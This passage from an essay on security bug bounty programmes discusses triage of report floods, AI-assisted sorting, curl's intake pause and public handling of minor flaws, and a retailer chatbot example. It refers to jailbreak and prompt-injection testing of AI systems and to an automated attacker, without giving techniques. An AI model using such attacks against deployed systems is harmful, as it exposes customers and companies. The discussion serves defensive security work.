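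Proof is more useful if software can check it. The retailer could require each report to include the exact messages used, then have a program replay them 20 times on a test copy before an employee reads the report. At one cent a conversation, checking 100 reports a week would cost $20. The program could close a report if no replay produces the forbidden outcome, but the reporter should receive an explanation and be allowed to appeal, because a rare flaw may not appear in 20 replays.

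AI can also sort reports that software can't replay. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, writes in *The Defender's Window* that AI sorts almost all of the company's initial security alerts before people get involved. The same approach may work less well on bounty reports, because they come from strangers and are less uniform than alerts from a company's own monitoring.

Suppose an AI system reads the retailer's 100 weekly reports and dismisses 60 of the 85 invalid ones, but also one of the 15 valid ones. Staff then have 39 reports to check, well within their capacity, and confirm 14 flaws a week instead of 12. But the flaw in the dismissed report may never get fixed, whereas one in the backlog still might be. Staff could recheck a sample of dismissals every week to estimate how often the system dismisses valid reports.

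Human triage isn't a perfect standard either. According to Help Net Security, ProjectDiscovery found that nearly half of security teams at organisations with at least 5,000 employees close findings or lower their priority without fully verifying them, because they lack time. ProjectDiscovery sells security tools, but its result fits the queue example. Brockman recommends starting with old alerts whose outcomes are known and letting a person make every decision. Once it trusted the results, a company would automate only narrowly defined dismissals.

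Limits based on reputation let staff spend their time on reports from people who have been right before. HackerOne now gives priority to researchers with a record of valid, reproducible and original findings, and Sprague acknowledges that everyone else waits longer. Such limits work better than trying to exclude bad reporters. LWN, a news site about Linux and open-source software, reports that the curl project tried banning people who used AI, but they could open new accounts. The project also asked reporters to declare their use of AI, and people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports.

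A newcomer may still have found the most serious flaw. This matters especially for AI. For example, the best early performer in Gray Swan's contest was a lawyer with no record in security research. The retailer could reserve 15 of its 80 weekly checks for first-time reporters, so that they don't wait indefinitely behind everyone else.

Invitation-only programmes control the number of reports more directly. Anthropic's first two-month test of its classifiers had 405 invited participants and produced 113 reports, about 13 a week. A small team can read that many carefully. But customers who find a flaw by accident can't report it through a private programme, so the company still needs a public channel, though it doesn't have to pay for reports made there.

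Pausing the intake of reports gives staff a rest but may not shorten the queue. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced that curl would accept no vulnerability reports from 1 July until 3 August 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts. Stenberg delayed the next release by two weeks to allow time for reports that might pile up.

If the retailer paused its programme for four weeks after week ten, its staff could clear the backlog of 200 in two and a half weeks, but they would then have no reports to sort for the rest of the pause. If researchers saved all 400 of their reports and sent them when the programme reopened, the backlog would be at least 400, compared with 280 if the programme had stayed open. A pause reduces the total only if some reports never arrive, for example because engineers have already fixed the flaws. Attackers keep working during a pause, and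 curl's break delayed by 33 days any report that someone would have sent on its first day.

Since late October, curl has instead handled low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where volunteers can help. Stenberg could quickly rate more than 90% of past submissions below high severity, so this makes most of the work public. He accepts that attackers get slightly more time to exploit minor flaws. In his newsletter of 21 November 2026, he wrote that newcomers were picking up public reports and proposing fixes. Only eight new reports had arrived that week, none of them a confirmed vulnerability, but one week is too short to show whether the policy reduced the number of reports.

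The retailer could do something similar for rude jokes or wrong opening hours. It shouldn't publish an attack that exposes customers' addresses, or anything that might help people jailbreak other companies' models.

Paying people to check reports would probably help projects like curl more than paying for patches, which is the obvious response to the Internet Bug Bounty's 80/20 split. Stenberg says a fix at curl is usually quick once he has confirmed the flaw, and Sprague also says the main delay comes before the repair. Google does now pay for repairs to Chrome. It offers a flat $2,000 for some medium-severity flaws, but only if the report includes a fix or leads directly to one.

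Flaws in AI systems can be slow to repair, and outsiders can't retrain a closed model. They can make retraining easier, though, by supplying material such as variations of the attack and similar harmless requests that the model should still answer. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty already reserves its top reward for reports that recommend steps or mitigations, according to SecurityWeek. The retailer could offer part of its reward for a good set of variations, then use some to train the repair and the rest to test it.

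### Whether programmes still need human hunters

Sprague argues that AI makes human researchers more valuable. She says companies that all use the same few models will have the same blind spots, while thousands of independent people start from different ideas. She thinks people are especially good at finding flaws in business logic, where each step works as designed but the result makes no sense for the company. At the retailer, such a flaw might let a customer return one item from a three-for-two offer and get back more than she paid for it.

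HackerOne earns its money by connecting companies with these researchers, so Sprague has a commercial interest in the argument. Her main evidence is that researchers earned over $47 million through its bounty platform in the first half of 2026, up more than 25% on a year earlier. This shows customers are paying more for reports, but not that people found the flaws without AI. Stenberg says all the hundreds of reports curl received in recent months involved AI to some extent. Sprague herself expects routine medium-severity findings to pay less, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) of 8 November.

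Some evidence for her view comes from companies that don't sell access to hunters. Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million for zero-click Pixel Titan M* (2026) reports that when Google changed its rewards in spring 2026, it said it was giving priority to flaws that are still difficult for automated tools. Google would have little reason to do this if it thought its own tools could find everything.

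Anthropic's scanner for open-source software shows more directly what AI does well and badly. In November it reported 45 findings in curl. Stenberg's newsletter of 14 November 2026 counted five as confirmed vulnerabilities, and his later assessment classed 36 as ordinary bugs, three as not bugs at all and one as completely wrong. The change recommended in that last finding would have introduced the vulnerability it described. The scanner was good at finding problems but far too often classed them as vulnerabilities. Stenberg says human reporters also misjudge severity, so the scan is stronger evidence for keeping a person in triage than for paying people to search.

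For AI systems the evidence is mixed, since OpenAI's automated attacker beat human red teamers at prompt injection by a wide margin. To find out what hunters add to its own testing, the retailer can run its automated attacker on the same version of the chatbot each time it confirms a bounty report, without giving the attacker any details of the flaw. If the attacker keeps finding the same flaws within a day, the retailer is paying hunters for work its software could do, and it could move those rewards to the kinds of flaws the software misses.
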